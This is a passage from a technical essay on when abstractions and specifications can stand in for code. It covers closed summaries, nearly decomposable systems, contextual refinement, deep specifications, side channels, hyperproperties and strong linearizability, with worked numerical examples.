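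In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) traces this kind of closure to symmetry. If rearranging the parts of a state only rearranges its possible futures in the same way, then grouping the rearranged states together gives a closed summary. The queue has such a symmetry, because moving every slot's contents one place round the ring and raising *j* by one changes no answer. For the four-slot queue of single bits, grouping states this way reduces 320 concrete states to 80. Ignoring the leftover bits in free slots then reduces the 80 to 31 lists.

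Rosas tested the idea on networks of 20 × 20 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in all their rotations and reflections. Summaries based on symmetry, such as the letter regardless of its orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later substantially better than random groupings with the same number of abstract states. Random groupings are easy to beat, so this confirms the theory but does not show that symmetry finds the best summaries. The closure is also not quite exact here, because neurons in this version of the network have no connections to themselves. This leaves a small term in each weighted sum that the overlaps do not cover, equal to 24/400 = 0.06 times the neuron's own value.

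A Hopfield network's overlaps form a closed summary because somebody chose the patterns first and calculated the weights from them. After ordinary training, a researcher has to look for a closed summary without knowing whether one exists.

### Nearly separate parts

Economists have studied the approximate version of this problem. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) examines *nearly decomposable* systems, whose variables fall into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. It shows that such a system behaves roughly like a set of independent subsystems together with a small aggregate system that has one variable per subsystem. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* (Iwasaki and Bhandari) repeats Herbert Simon's example, in which the groups are rooms with good walls, divided into offices by poor partitions.

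Suppose there are two rooms. Offices 1 and 2 are in the first, offices 3 and 4 in the second, and only offices 2 and 3 share a wall. Each minute, an office's new temperature is a weighted average of the old ones:

| New temperature | Office 1 | Office 2 | Office 3 | Office 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Office 2 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Office 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
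| Office 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The average temperature of the first room changes each minute by 0.005 times the temperature difference between offices 3 and 2. That difference can't be calculated from the two room averages, so the averages lack closure. If we approximate by treating every office as if it were at its room's average, the gap between the rooms shrinks by exactly 1% a minute. If office 1 starts at 30 degrees and the others at 20, the full system and the approximation compare as follows.

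| Minute | Offices 1 to 4 | Gap between room averages | Gap by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 20, 20, 20 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 27, 23, 20, 20 | 5.00 | 4.95 |
| 5 | 25.01, 24.83, 20.12, 20.05 | 4.84 | 4.75 |
| 70 | 23.79, 23.75, 21.25, 21.21 | 2.54 | 2.47 |
| 300 | 22.63, 22.63, 22.37, 22.37 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The four stages that Iwasaki and Bhandari describe are visible here. The offices in each room first approach a common temperature, almost as if the other room did not exist, and nearly reach it within about five minutes. After that, the two offices in each room warm or cool together, and over some hours the whole building approaches 22.5 degrees.

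The approximation is inaccurate for the first few minutes. At minute 1 it would put office 1 at about 25 degrees, when the true figure is 27. Later, it shrinks the gap slightly too fast, because the office next to the leaky wall always stays a little closer to the other room's temperature. The true gap eventually halves every 70 minutes, rather than every 69 as in the approximation. The error in degrees shrinks along with the gap, but it grows as a share of the gap, from about 2% at minute 5 to nearly 7% at minute 300.

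Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of the method to three things: the maximum coupling ε between the groups, how sensitive each group is to small changes in its numbers (its conditioning), and how far each group is from splitting into smaller ones. He also derived a procedure for computing estimates in ε². The offices show how the first and third matter. Let *k* be the share that passes through a partition each minute, here 0.30, and ε the share that passes through the wall, here 0.01. The error in the factor by which the gap shrinks each minute is then close to ε²/(2*k*), or about 0.00017. Doubling ε quadruples the error, and halving *k* doubles it. Iwasaki and Bhandari take a further condition from Courtois's work, that the slowest pattern of change in each group must outlast all the other patterns in every group.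 A room with a nearly airtight partition would violate this condition, because its two offices would still differ in temperature after the rooms had evened out, so no single temperature could describe that room.

The commuting condition itself can also be relaxed. *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence* (2026) defines a *closure error*, the size of the difference between stepping then summarising and summarising then stepping. For the gap between the rooms, it is 0.05 degrees in the first minute, when office 1 is much hotter than its neighbour, and about 0.001 degrees five minutes later. A single figure for the closure error therefore means little without the states over which it was measured. Jenner makes the related point that most abstractions of neural networks will commute only roughly, so a usable definition probably needs a probability distribution over inputs or states,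 and a rule *g* that gives probabilities for the next abstract state.

### Several steps for one

So far, each step of the full system has matched one step of the summary, but real programs rarely work that way. In the array queue, *remove* changes two variables, *j* and *n*, and a processor changes one before the other. Suppose the full queue has slots 8, 5, 9, 2 and *j* = 1, so it holds the list 5, 9, 2, 8. If *j* changes to 2 first, the abstraction map gives 9, 2, 8, 5 until *n* drops to 3. If *n* drops first, the map gives 5, 9, 2 until *j* changes. Either way, the intermediate list matches neither the list before the call nor the list after it, which is 9, 2, 8.

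The usual remedy is to apply the abstraction map only between calls. The condition becomes *A*(*f*ᵏ(*m*)) = *g*(*A*(*m*)), where *f*ᵏ means *k* steps in a row and *k* is the number of steps the call takes. Jenner lists the need to combine steps as a limitation of the simple framework and expects a moderate extension to handle it.

Such an extension has to constrain the moments at which the map applies, because spacing them out can turn a summary of the mechanism into a summary of the results without changing the formula. If the map applies at every check of *r* in Euclid's program, another program matches only if it goes through the same remainders. If the map applies only at the start and the end, every correct program matches, including the slower one that tries 18, 17, 16 and so on.

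### Merging neurons

In a network that works layer by layer, each layer is a step, and merging neurons within a layer is an abstraction map. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) gave an exact condition for merging neurons without changing the network's input-output relation. Neurons can be merged into a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias (a constant added to the neuron's input) and the same total weight from each group in the previous layer. This condition is much like the one for lumping a Markov chain, with weights in place of probabilities.

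Trained weights rarely match so exactly. An earlier and looser method, *DeepAbstract* (2020), merges two neurons whose activations are very close on every input in a dataset. It deletes one and adds its outgoing weight to the other's. If both activations are 2.0 and the outgoing weights are 0.5 and −0.3, the two neurons together contribute 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 to the next neuron, and the merged neuron also contributes 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.4. If the second neuron is the one deleted and its activation is actually 2.1, the true contribution is 0.37 and the merged neuron is off by 0.03. On inputs unlike the dataset, the two activations could be much further apart.

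*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) deals with that risk by replacing a group of similar neurons with a constant and adding an error term large enough to cover every value they could take. The true output is then certain to lie within a known range. The summary loses precision in exchange for this guarantee, because the range is a loose specification of the output and doesn't predict its exact value.

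Some recent work applies lumping to training, where the weights change at random from step to step. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) finds the coarsest sound grouping for a finite training system by repeated splitting. It first groups states that look the same from outside, then splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some other group, and repeats the splitting until no group needs it. According to the paper, grouping states by their future outputs is not always enough. In the raffle, for example, a client who sees only the announcement gets the same probabilities from a program that draws early and one that draws late, so grouping by future outputs puts their starting states together. But the early program then moves to a state with a definite winner and the late one does not, so the merged state has no fixed probabilities for which group comes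 next.

Modules are more complicated because other modules supply their inputs. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) extends lumpability from a single Markov chain to networks of *transducers*, machines that turn a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. Removing a transducer and its internal states gives a valid coarser description only if the remaining transducers keep exactly the same probabilities for their outputs given their inputs.

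## When can a specification replace the code?

A programmer who writes a client wants to be able to tell whether it will work by reading only its code and the specifications of the modules it uses. Whether the specifications are enough depends on how closely the implementations match them. Computer scientists describe this match with two relations, refinement and contextual equivalence.

### Refinement and contextual equivalence

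Both relations compare *behaviours*. A behaviour of a complete program is the sequence of observable events in one of its runs, such as inputs and outputs, whether or not the run ever ends. Song and Cho (2025), in *CCR 2.0*, write Beh(*T*) for the set of all behaviours of a program *T*. They define refinement between complete programs as

Beh(*T*) ⊆ Beh(*S*),

which means that *S* could also have done anything that *T* does.

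A module does nothing until other code calls it, so the definition for modules needs a *context*, which is the rest of a complete program, including the module's clients. Let *C* ⊕ *T* be the context *C* linked with the module *T*. Then *T* *contextually refines* *S* if Beh(*C* ⊕ *T*) ⊆ Beh(*C* ⊕ *S*) for every context *C*. Two modules are *contextually equivalent* if each contextually refines the other. *S* can be a specification if it is written as an abstract program, which may choose freely among the permitted answers.

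Refinement preserves only conclusions that hold for every permitted behaviour. For example, the storage manager from earlier must answer each request with a block at least as large as the size requested. If a client requests 1 unit and prints the size of the block it gets, it can print 1, 2, 3 or 4 when the specification stands in for the module. With the implementation that always returns the 4-unit block, it prints 4. Someone who reads only the client and the specification can conclude that the client never prints 5 with any correct implementation, because the implementation's behaviours are a subset of those the specification permits. The reader can't conclude that the client will sometimes print 2, or that it always prints 4 with this implementation.

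Contextual equivalence preserves much more. If two implementations are equivalent, any conclusion about a client's observable behaviour with one also holds with the other. The implementation that always picks the exact size and the one that always picks the 4-unit block both refine the specification, but they are not equivalent, since this client prints 1 only with the first.

Song, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Contextual Refinement (CCR)*, point out two practical advantages of contextual refinement. Programmers can chain proofs, because if *T* refines *M* and *M* refines *S*, then *T* refines *S*. They can also verify modules separately, because if *T*₁ refines *S*₁ and *T*₂ refines *S*₂, then *T*₁ ⊕ *T*₂ refines *S*₁ ⊕ *S*₂. This second property holds because we can replace *T*₁ with *S*₁, treating *T*₂ as part of the context, and then replace *T*₂ with *S*₂, treating *S*₁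 as part of the context. Each replacement is safe because the definition of contextual refinement covers every context.

### Two queues that no client can tell apart

Nobody can test a module in every context, so a claim of equivalence needs a proof that covers them all. The computer scientist John Reynolds worked out how to give one. He started from the belief that, in a language with a sound type system, a program's meaning should never depend on how its primitive types are represented, which programmers call *representation independence*. The usual way to prove it for two implementations is to find a relation between their internal states that every operation preserves.

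*Internalizing Representation Independence with Univalence* (Angiuli, Cavallo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with two queues. One keeps a single list with the newest item first, so it has to go through the whole list to remove the oldest. The other, a *batched queue*, adds new items to the front of one list and removes old items from the front of a second. Whenever the second list is empty, the queue reverses the first list and moves it there.

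| Call | Single list | Batched queue: first list, second list |
|---|---|---|
| add 7 | [7] | [ ], [7] |
| add 5 | [5, 7] | [5], [7] |
| add 9 | [9, 5, 7] | [9, 5], [7] |
| remove | [9, 5] | [ ], [5, 9] |
| add 2 | [2, 9, 5] | [2], [5, 9] |

The relation is that the single list equals the first list followed by the reverse of the second. In the bottom row, reversing [5, 9] gives [9, 5], and putting [2] in front gives [2, 9, 5]. Every operation preserves this:

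- Two new queues are related, because all the lists are empty.
- *add* puts the item on the front of the single list and on the front of the first batched list, so the two sides still match.
- *remove* takes the last item of the single list, which is also the front item of the second batched list.
- When the batched queue moves its first list across, it reverses the list, and the relation reverses it back.

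The proof now covers every client. The two queues start in related states, so the client's first call gives the same result with either. Since the client has received the same results in both cases, it makes the same next call, which again gives the same result, and so on for the rest of the run. *Logical Relations as Types* (2020) formally proves, for this pair of queues, that any client that returns true or false returns the same answer with both.

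The relation doesn't have to pair the states one to one. The single list [2, 9, 5] also matches a batched queue with the lists [2, 9] and [5], which results from adding 5, 9 and 2 to a new queue. Neither implementation has to be simpler than the other. An array queue, with its start position and leftover items, is related to a batched queue whenever both hold the same items in the same order, although neither internal state determines the other. The queue that stores only a log of past calls can be related to the others too. Any two deterministic modules that always give the same answers have a relation of this kind, because we can pair the states they reach after the same calls. So the existence of the relation shows nothing about how the modules work beyond the fact that their answers agree.

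The proof assumes that a client can affect or examine the queue only by calling its operations. In a language that lets any code read any memory address, a client could print the batched queue's first list and tell which implementation it was using. The proof also compares the implementations only with each other. Two modules that returned the newest item first would also pass, though neither would be a queue. A programmer therefore still needs a specification of what both should do.

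### Shallow and deep specifications

Many specifications allow implementations that behave differently from one another. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) calls these specifications *shallow* and gives types and ordinary program contracts as examples. A *deep* specification has *implementation independence*, meaning that any two implementations of it are contextually equivalent. Without this property, some client behaves differently with two correct implementations, so no one can predict that client's behaviour from its code and the specification alone.

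Their example of a shallow specification is a *partial correctness* contract for a factorial function, which, like Turner's condition for greatest common divisors, doesn't require the program to halt. An implementation that multiplies the numbers from 1 to *n* meets the contract, and so does one that loops forever. But a client that calls the function on 5 and then prints "done" will print it only with the first implementation.

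Adding a requirement that the function must halt makes this contract deep, because the factorial of 5 has only one correct value. The same requirement would not make the storage manager's contract deep, because it would still allow several blocks. Gu and colleagues therefore focus on *deterministic* specifications, which fix a single result for each state and call. A client linked with any implementation of such a specification must behave as it would with the specification itself, which allows only one behaviour for any given external events, such as keystrokes. A specification that leaves some choice open can also be deep if no client can observe the choice, but Gu and colleagues left that case for future work.

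Determinism also makes the proofs easier. Proving refinement normally requires showing that the specification permits everything the implementation might do. If the implementation is deterministic too, it is enough to show that it can reproduce each step of the specification, possibly using several steps of its own. Because the implementation can do only one thing, showing that it can do what the specification requires also shows that it does nothing else.

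A specification exact enough to replace the code takes away some of the implementer's freedom. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the specification of a memory allocator requires it to hand out the free page with the lowest number, although most clients only need some free page. The implementer can't choose the most recently freed page instead, much as Parnas's unnecessary rule about the order of the rotated lines excluded good designs. But the allocator's rule lets someone reading a client's code predict the page number.

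### A thread queue described twice

An operating system keeps queues of *threads*, sequences of instructions that take turns on a processor. In Gu and colleagues' C module for these queues, each thread has a control block with links to the previous and next threads in its queue, and each queue records its first and last thread. They specify the module at two levels. The lower-level specification is almost a copy of the code, with mathematical tables in place of arrays and numbers in place of pointers. The higher-level specification represents each queue as a list of thread numbers.

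Suppose threads 3, 8 and 5 are waiting in a queue in that order, and a client calls *dequeue*, which removes and returns the first thread.

| Description | Before the call | After *dequeue* returns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Queue record | first 3, last 5 | first 8, last 5 |
| Block of thread 3 | next 8 | next 8 (left over) |
| Block of thread 8 | previous 3, next 5 | previous none, next 5 |
| Block of thread 5 | previous 8 | previous 8 |
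| List of threads | [3, 8, 5] | [8, 5] |

The lower-level specification contains everything in the first four rows, down to the leftover link in block 3. Proving that the C code meets it is easy because the two match almost line for line, but a reader of the client would have to keep track of the links. The list is much easier to reason with but harder to connect to the code. Gu and colleagues therefore prove that the code matches the linked blocks and that the blocks match the list, then combine the two proofs.

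The two levels also handle an empty queue differently. The lower-level *dequeue* returns 0, meaning no thread. The list specification defines no result for an empty list, so a client that calls *dequeue* on one has gone wrong. Gu and colleagues' definition of refinement guarantees nothing about a client that goes wrong when it runs on the specification. Someone who relies on the specification therefore has to check that the client never calls *dequeue* on an empty queue.

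Both specifications are deterministic and therefore deep, but one retains nearly all the mechanism and the other very little. Depth depends on whether a specification determines everything a client can observe, not on how much it condenses the internals.

### Two interfaces to the same memory

Even a deep specification can mislead if other code can change the same memory. Suppose a second module lets clients reset a thread, which clears the links in its control block. This module's specification describes each thread as a separate record and doesn't mention queues, and its code meets that specification. A client puts threads 3, 8 and 5 in a queue, resets thread 8, and then calls *dequeue* three times. The calls return 3, 8 and no thread, because block 8 no longer has a link to 5. According to the list specification, the third call should return 5. Each module is correct on its own, but one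 interface's *abstract state* is a list and the other's is a set of separate records, and the two conflict.

Gu and colleagues prevent this by arranging a system into *layers*. Each layer has an interface with one abstract state, and code above the layer can reach the memory below only through that interface. They enforce this in their proofs by removing the upper code's permission to access that memory directly. Two modules can sit side by side only if they share the same abstract state. The reset module would have to go above the thread queue and use its operations, or go below it, and then the queue's interface would have to change to account for resets.

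Gu and colleagues used this method to build several versions of mCertiKOS, a *kernel* (the core of an operating system). The most realistic version has 37 layers and can run Linux as a guest inside it. They wrote the proofs in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. Planning and developing the base kernel took 9.5 person-months, and linking the code and extracting it from Coq took 2 more. The version that runs Linux took another 1.5. They report that this version took less than one person-year in total, which fits these figures if the 2 months of linking and extraction are left out.

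That kernel has about 3,000 lines of verified C and assembly code. Another 470 lines were not verified, including part of the start-up procedure and a function for copying memory. The device drivers and the tool that turns assembly into machine code were also unverified. Gu and colleagues compare the kernel with seL4, an earlier verified kernel whose specification had no such layers. seL4 has 7,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years. They suggest that dependencies among seL4's parts may explain the difference. The comparison is only suggestive, because the kernels have different features and the mCertiKOS team could adapt CompCert, an existing verified compiler.

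### When a module calls its client

Layers work best when calls go in one direction, from clients down to the modules they use. But many modules also make *callbacks*, calls to code that a client supplies. Buechi and Weck (1997), in *Black-Box Specifications Are Insufficient*, argue that preconditions and postconditions cannot describe such modules adequately. In their example, a module holds a text and a view displays it. When the text changes, the module calls the view, which then calls the module to get the current text.

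Suppose the text is "cart" and a client deletes the third letter. The postcondition requires that the text be "cat" when *delete* returns. One implementation removes the letter and then calls the view, so the screen shows "cat". Another calls the view before removing the letter, so the view reads "cart" and leaves it on the screen until the next change. Both meet the postcondition, because it applies only after *delete* has returned, and the view reads the text before that.

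Making the intermediate text unreadable would solve only part of the problem. Buechi and Weck also describe an operation that copies a document together with its view, which requires two outside calls. Whoever writes the view's copying code needs to know whether the document has already been copied. They add that programmers who can't find such facts in the specification tend to experiment with the module and rely on the results, which may not hold for a replacement module.

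Their solution, in *Components Should Be Grey Boxes* (1997), is a specification that reveals the part of the mechanism that clients need. For the text module, a *grey-box* specification of *delete* might read:

- Remove the letter from the text, by any method.
- Then tell each view, in any order, which position has changed.

The implementer can still store the text in any way. The specification fixes only the order of the change and the callbacks, and therefore what text each view reads. After comparing several notations, Buechi and Weck favoured specifications written much like programs, in which some steps state only a condition that must be made true.

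The objection applies to specifications that describe only the start and end of a call. A callback is also an output, since control and information leave the module through it. Contextual refinement already covers this case, because its contexts include views that read the text and print what they find. The two versions of *delete* are therefore not contextually equivalent. A grey-box specification records the moments when the rest of the system can detect something and omits what happens between them.

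### Modules that depend on their context

Covering every context has a disadvantage, because some contexts are absurd. Song and Cho give the example of a map, a module that stores a number under each key. The client calls *init* to allocate zeroed memory, then *set* and *get* to store and read values. In the abstract version, every key starts at zero and *init* does nothing. Suppose a client calls *init*, stores 42 under key 0, calls *init* again and prints that key's value. The code prints 0, because the second *init* allocates new zeroed memory, while the abstract version prints 42. The code therefore fails to refine the abstract version, even though nobody is supposed to call *init* twice.

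Changing the abstract *init* so that it clears the map would not cover every misuse, because a client might also read a key beyond the allocated memory. The result would then depend on whatever was there. A specification that covered every such misuse would soon be as complicated as the code. It would be better to require clients to call *init* at most once and use only keys within range, and to prove refinement under those conditions.

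Song and colleagues' *conditional contextual refinement* does this by adding the conditions to the abstract module as executable checks. An *assumption* checks what the module receives from its context. If it fails, the abstract module may do anything, so any implementation refines it from then on. A *guarantee* checks what the module must provide to others. If it fails, the abstract module has no behaviours, so no implementation that does anything can refine it. In a proof about a module, we can therefore take its assumptions for granted but must establish its guarantees.

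The paper's example is a module whose only operation, *do*, prints an error message if it is called a second time. The abstract version of *do* does nothing, so it can replace the code only if *do* is called at most once. A token that nobody can copy represents this condition. The main program starts with the token, must guarantee that it hands the token over before each call to *do*, and never gets it back. If it calls *do* twice, it has no token for the second call, so the proof fails for the main program, which is where the mistake is. The token exists only in the abstract versions, not in the actual code. Once every module of a complete program has its proof, a general theorem cancels each assumption against the matching guarantee, leaving ordinary, unconditional refinement between the actual program and the abstract one.

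The method also covers modules that call each other. In Song and colleagues' main example, middleware runs an application, which in turn calls the middleware's *put* and *get* to store values. Gu and colleagues' layers don't allow such mutual dependence or the passing of pointers between modules. Song and colleagues note that, because of the restriction on pointers, the CertiKOS kernel could not allocate memory while running and used only variables of fixed size. They believe their method could remove both restrictions, but they did not try it on that kernel.

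They give two implementations of the middleware. One keeps the values for keys 0 to 99 in a fast array, and the other keeps a fast copy for the first key that the application uses. A single intermediate specification covers both by allowing each new key to use either fast storage or an ordinary map. As long as the map module works properly, *get* returns the latest value in either case, so the application can't detect the choice. Gu and colleagues left this kind of harmless choice for future work.

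Later research has mostly made conditional proofs easier to combine and extended them to more kinds of program. Song and Cho found that the original theory had no general rule for chaining these proofs. One proof showed that the code refined an intermediate version with conditions attached, but the next proof started from that version without the conditions, so the two could not be joined directly. CCR 2.0 has a rule that joins them and combines their conditions. For example, a programmer can add a compact map that stores 32-bit numbers, prove that it refines the 64-bit map as long as the values fit, and reuse the existing proof that connects the 64-bit map to the abstract one.

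CCR 2.0 does not cover concurrent programs, which run several threads at once. In *ConCRIS*, Yoon, Yi and colleagues (2025) extend a related framework to such programs. In *CRIS*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) deal with programs that combine verified code with unverified code, which may produce output or run forever. *Contextual Refinement of Higher Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* presents a logic for concurrent programs that also make random choices.

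### The conditions

A programmer can reason about a client from a module's specification, without reading the module's code, under these conditions:

1. The implementation refines the specification in every context that the specification allows.
2. The client, and everything else in its context, meets the assumptions in the specification, such as calling *init* only once.
3. No other code can reach the module's memory through an interface with a conflicting abstract state.
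4. If the module calls other code while it runs, the specification gives the order of those calls and whatever the other code can observe during them.
5. The definition of behaviour includes every kind of observation that the conclusion depends on. Timing, leaked secrets and the probabilities of random results are often missing.
6. To predict exactly what the client will do, the specification must also be deep. If it is shallow, the programmer can draw only conclusions that hold for every behaviour it permits.

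## What can a specification leave out that still matters?

The proof that no client can tell the single-list queue from the batched queue assumes that clients observe only the results of calls. A client that could also measure time could easily tell them apart, because removing the oldest item from a single list takes longer as the list grows. Contextual equivalence therefore depends on what clients can observe. If they can observe more, two implementations that were equivalent may stop being so, but any that already differed will still differ.

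Whether a specification is adequate depends on such a list. The specification must fix or limit everything on the list that some client relies on, because correct implementations may differ in anything it leaves open.

### Time and resources

Suppose a client adds 1,000 items to a queue and then removes them all. Count one step whenever the queue passes over an item, moves it or discards it. With the single list, the first removal goes through 1,000 items, the next through 999 and so on, for a total of 500,500 steps. The batched queue, which meets the same specification, moves 999 items across during the first removal and discards one item per call, so it takes 1,999 steps.

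The computer scientist Gregor Kiczales argued in 1992 that this is a general problem. Embedded Artistry's reading notes, *Paper*, quote at length from his essay *Towards a New Model of Abstraction in Software Engineering*. In his example, a programmer builds a spreadsheet by making every cell a small window in an existing window system. The code is short and gives the right results, but it may run too slowly to be useful. The window system's programmer had to guess how clients would use it, and any guess favours some clients over others. The interface hides that guess, but a client's programmer needs to know it to predict how fast the program will run.

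Kiczales described two ways programmers work around this. Some rewrite the missing part themselves, which makes the client larger. Others keep the module but write contorted code to suit its hidden workings. For example, they place data close together in memory because they know how the operating system moves it around. Such code is hard to move to another machine because nothing in it explains why it was written that way.

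Kiczales's remedy was to give a module two interfaces. Clients use the first for the module's ordinary operations. The second is optional and lets a client adjust how the module works inside, so the spreadsheet might ask for a representation that suits thousands of tiny windows. Kiczales wanted each adjustment to affect only the client that made it, and he wanted clients to be able to make one without learning the rest of the second interface. He advised designers to add these controls gradually, in response to complaints.

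The second interface gives a client some control over how many steps its calls take, but it doesn't specify the number. A *cost-aware* specification includes that information. If putting an item into the queue also counts as a step, any *n* calls to a new batched queue take at most 2*n* steps in total. Adding this limit to the specification rules out the single list, because the list takes 501,500 steps for the 2,000 calls above and the limit allows only 4,000. A limit on the total isn't enough for a music player that must respond within a hundredth of a second every time, because one of the batched queue's removals took 1,000 steps. The music player needs a limit on each call, which the array queue, unlike the batched queue, can meet.

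Timing can also reveal secrets. Suppose a module compares a guess with a stored four-digit code and stops at the first wrong digit. Its specification requires only that it return true if the guess matches and false otherwise. Someone who sees only the answers may need 10,000 guesses, but someone who can also time the calls precisely can find the digits one at a time, with at most ten guesses for each digit and 40 in total.

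The usual remedy is a *constant-time* specification, which requires that changing only the secret not change the timing. Despite the name, the time may still vary with public inputs, such as the length of the guess. Programmers usually meet the requirement by keeping the sequence of branches and memory addresses the same for every secret. Here, the module could always compare all four digits before it returns a result.

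A processor can meet the specification in its manual and still leak information. The Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploit the way a processor guesses which branch a program will take and starts executing the instructions there. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, and the program continues with the values the manual prescribes. But data fetched on the wrong branch may remain in the cache, a small, fast memory, and another program can sometimes detect this by timing its own reads.

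*A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems* (Guanciale, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) examines this kind of gap in a separation kernel, which keeps programs isolated from one another. It considers refinements that add state variables, which may give an observer new powers or open a side channel. For example, a refinement may add a cache that is missing from the more abstract description of the machine. A constant-time specification meant to withstand Spectre has to cover the cache and the instructions the processor runs after a wrong guess, as well as the official ones.

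### Secrets and sets of runs

Suppose a module holds a secret bit, and its specification allows it to return either bit when a client calls it. If we write each run as (secret, answer), the specification permits (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). An implementation that always returns the secret has only the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The specification permits both, so the implementation is a correct refinement. But a client that knows the code learns the secret from the answer, while a client that knows only the specification can't tell which bit the secret is.

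In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider gave a general account of requirements like this. They call a set of runs a *trace property*. "The answer is 0 or 1" is a trace property because we can check it by looking at each run separately. A *hyperproperty* is a set of trace properties, so whether a system satisfies it depends on the system's whole set of runs. In the example, the secrecy requirement is that every run has a matching run with the other secret and the same answer. The specification's four runs satisfy this, but the implementation fails because it has the run (1, 1) without the run (0, 1).

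Refinement only removes runs, so it preserves every trace property but can break a requirement that certain runs exist. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that a secure system can have an insecure refinement because hyperproperties are not always closed under subsets.

The problem affects service level agreements as well as secrets. Clarkson and Schneider also count these agreements among the policies that hyperproperties can express. Suppose an agreement limits the average response time over all possible runs to two seconds, and a specification permits three runs that take 1, 1 and 4 seconds. Their average is two seconds, so the specification meets the agreement. An implementation that has only the 4-second run still refines the specification, but its average of four seconds exceeds the limit.

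Ways to protect a secret differ in how much freedom they leave the implementer. The simplest is to remove any choice of output. If the specification requires the module to return 0 every time, no correct answer can depend on the secret.

A second approach is to choose a stricter secrecy requirement that refinement can't break. One such requirement is that any two runs with the same public inputs give the same answers. Removing runs can't create a pair that disagrees, so every refinement of a system that meets this requirement also meets it. The specification that allows any bit fails this requirement because it permits both 0 and 1, so the designer learns of the danger before anyone has written code. But the requirement also forbids harmless variation, such as an answer decided by a fair coin toss.

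The remaining option is to leave the specification loose and check secrecy separately for each implementation. This allows the coin toss, but a client's programmer can't confirm secrecy by reading the specification.

To an implementer, "any bit" here means they may choose whichever answer is convenient. Ordinary refinement preserves that meaning, but not the one that matters to someone worried about secrecy, which is that an outsider should remain uncertain.

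### Chance in concurrent programs

Even when a program's possible results stay the same, their probabilities can change. This can happen when several processes run at once and share an object, such as a counter or a stored number. An *atomic* operation on the object happens in an instant, so no other process can act during it. Software versions of these operations usually take several steps, and other processes can act between those steps.

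The usual standard of correctness is *linearizability*. Calls to a linearizable object may overlap, but their results must match those of some sequence of atomic operations. If one call finished before another began, the sequence must keep them in that order. Calls that overlapped can go in either order.

*Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) shows that this standard can fail a client that tosses coins. One example uses a register, an object that stores a single number, which starts at 1. A writer writes 2, tosses a fair coin that gives either 0 or 2, and writes the result. Meanwhile, a reader reads the register once. A scheduler chooses which process takes each step so as to minimize the average value the reader gets.

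If the operations are atomic, the lowest possible average is 1. Reading before both writes always gives 1, and reading between them gives 2. Reading after both gives 0 or 2 with equal probability, which averages 1. Waiting to see the coin doesn't lower the average, because the register already holds 2 when the writer tosses the coin. If the coin gives 2, the reader gets 2 whether it reads before or after the second write.

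We can now replace the atomic register with a known linearizable implementation that uses three bits, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The register's value is the position of the first bit that is 1. To write a value, the writer sets the bit at that position to 1 and then sets the lower bits to 0, working downwards. To read, the reader goes up from bit 0 until it finds a 1. It then goes back down through the lower bits in case one has changed to 1, and returns the lowest position where it found a 1.

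The scheduler can take advantage of the reader's double check by pausing it at the top of its climb:

| Step | Bits 0, 1, 2 if the coin gives 0 | Bits 0, 1, 2 if the coin gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Reader goes up, finds the 1 in bit 1 and pauses | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| Writer writes 2 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| Writer writes the coin's number | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| Reader goes down and checks bit 0 | returns 0 | returns 1 |

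The average is now ½, although the scheduler fixed the order of all the steps in advance, independently of the coin. Each run is correct on its own, because a result of 0 matches an atomic read after both writes and a result of 1 matches an atomic read before both writes. But the writer tosses the coin while the read is still in progress, and the toss determines which of these atomic reads the result matches.

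Golab and colleagues' remedy is *strong linearizability*. It requires a way to assign every unfinished run a sequence of atomic operations that later steps can only add to at the end.

The three-bit register fails this test. Just before the coin toss, the first write, which writes 2, has finished and the read has not. If the sequence already puts the read before that write, the read must return 1, which is wrong if the coin gives 0. If it puts the read straight after the write, the read must return 2, which happens in neither run. If the sequence doesn't include the read yet, the read has to come after the write and can't return 1, which is wrong if the coin gives 2.

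"Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation" proves that replacing atomic objects with strongly linearizable ones gives no extra power to a scheduler that sees every coin toss immediately, and that in general no weaker condition is enough. It also proves that no equally general condition gives this guarantee for a weaker scheduler, which can't step in between a coin toss and the same process's next operation. Atomic objects are therefore harder to replace safely under the weaker scheduler.

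We can check linearizability one run at a time, but strong linearizability applies to a set of runs, like the secrecy requirements above. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) treats strong linearizability as a matter of preserving hyperproperties.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

Clients may have legitimate needs that a specification doesn't cover, but they can also come to depend on a module's accidental behaviour. The software engineer Hyrum Wright observed at Google that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, regardless of what is promised in the documentation. Programmers call this *Hyrum's law*.

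For example, the array queue's specification doesn't cover calling *front* on an empty queue, so one implementer returns 0. A programmer whose client stores only positive numbers discovers this and uses a result of 0 to test whether the queue is empty. A later version of the queue stops with an error message instead. Both versions are correct and the client is at fault, but the client still stops working because of the update. Researchers have tried to measure how often updates to real libraries break clients this way.

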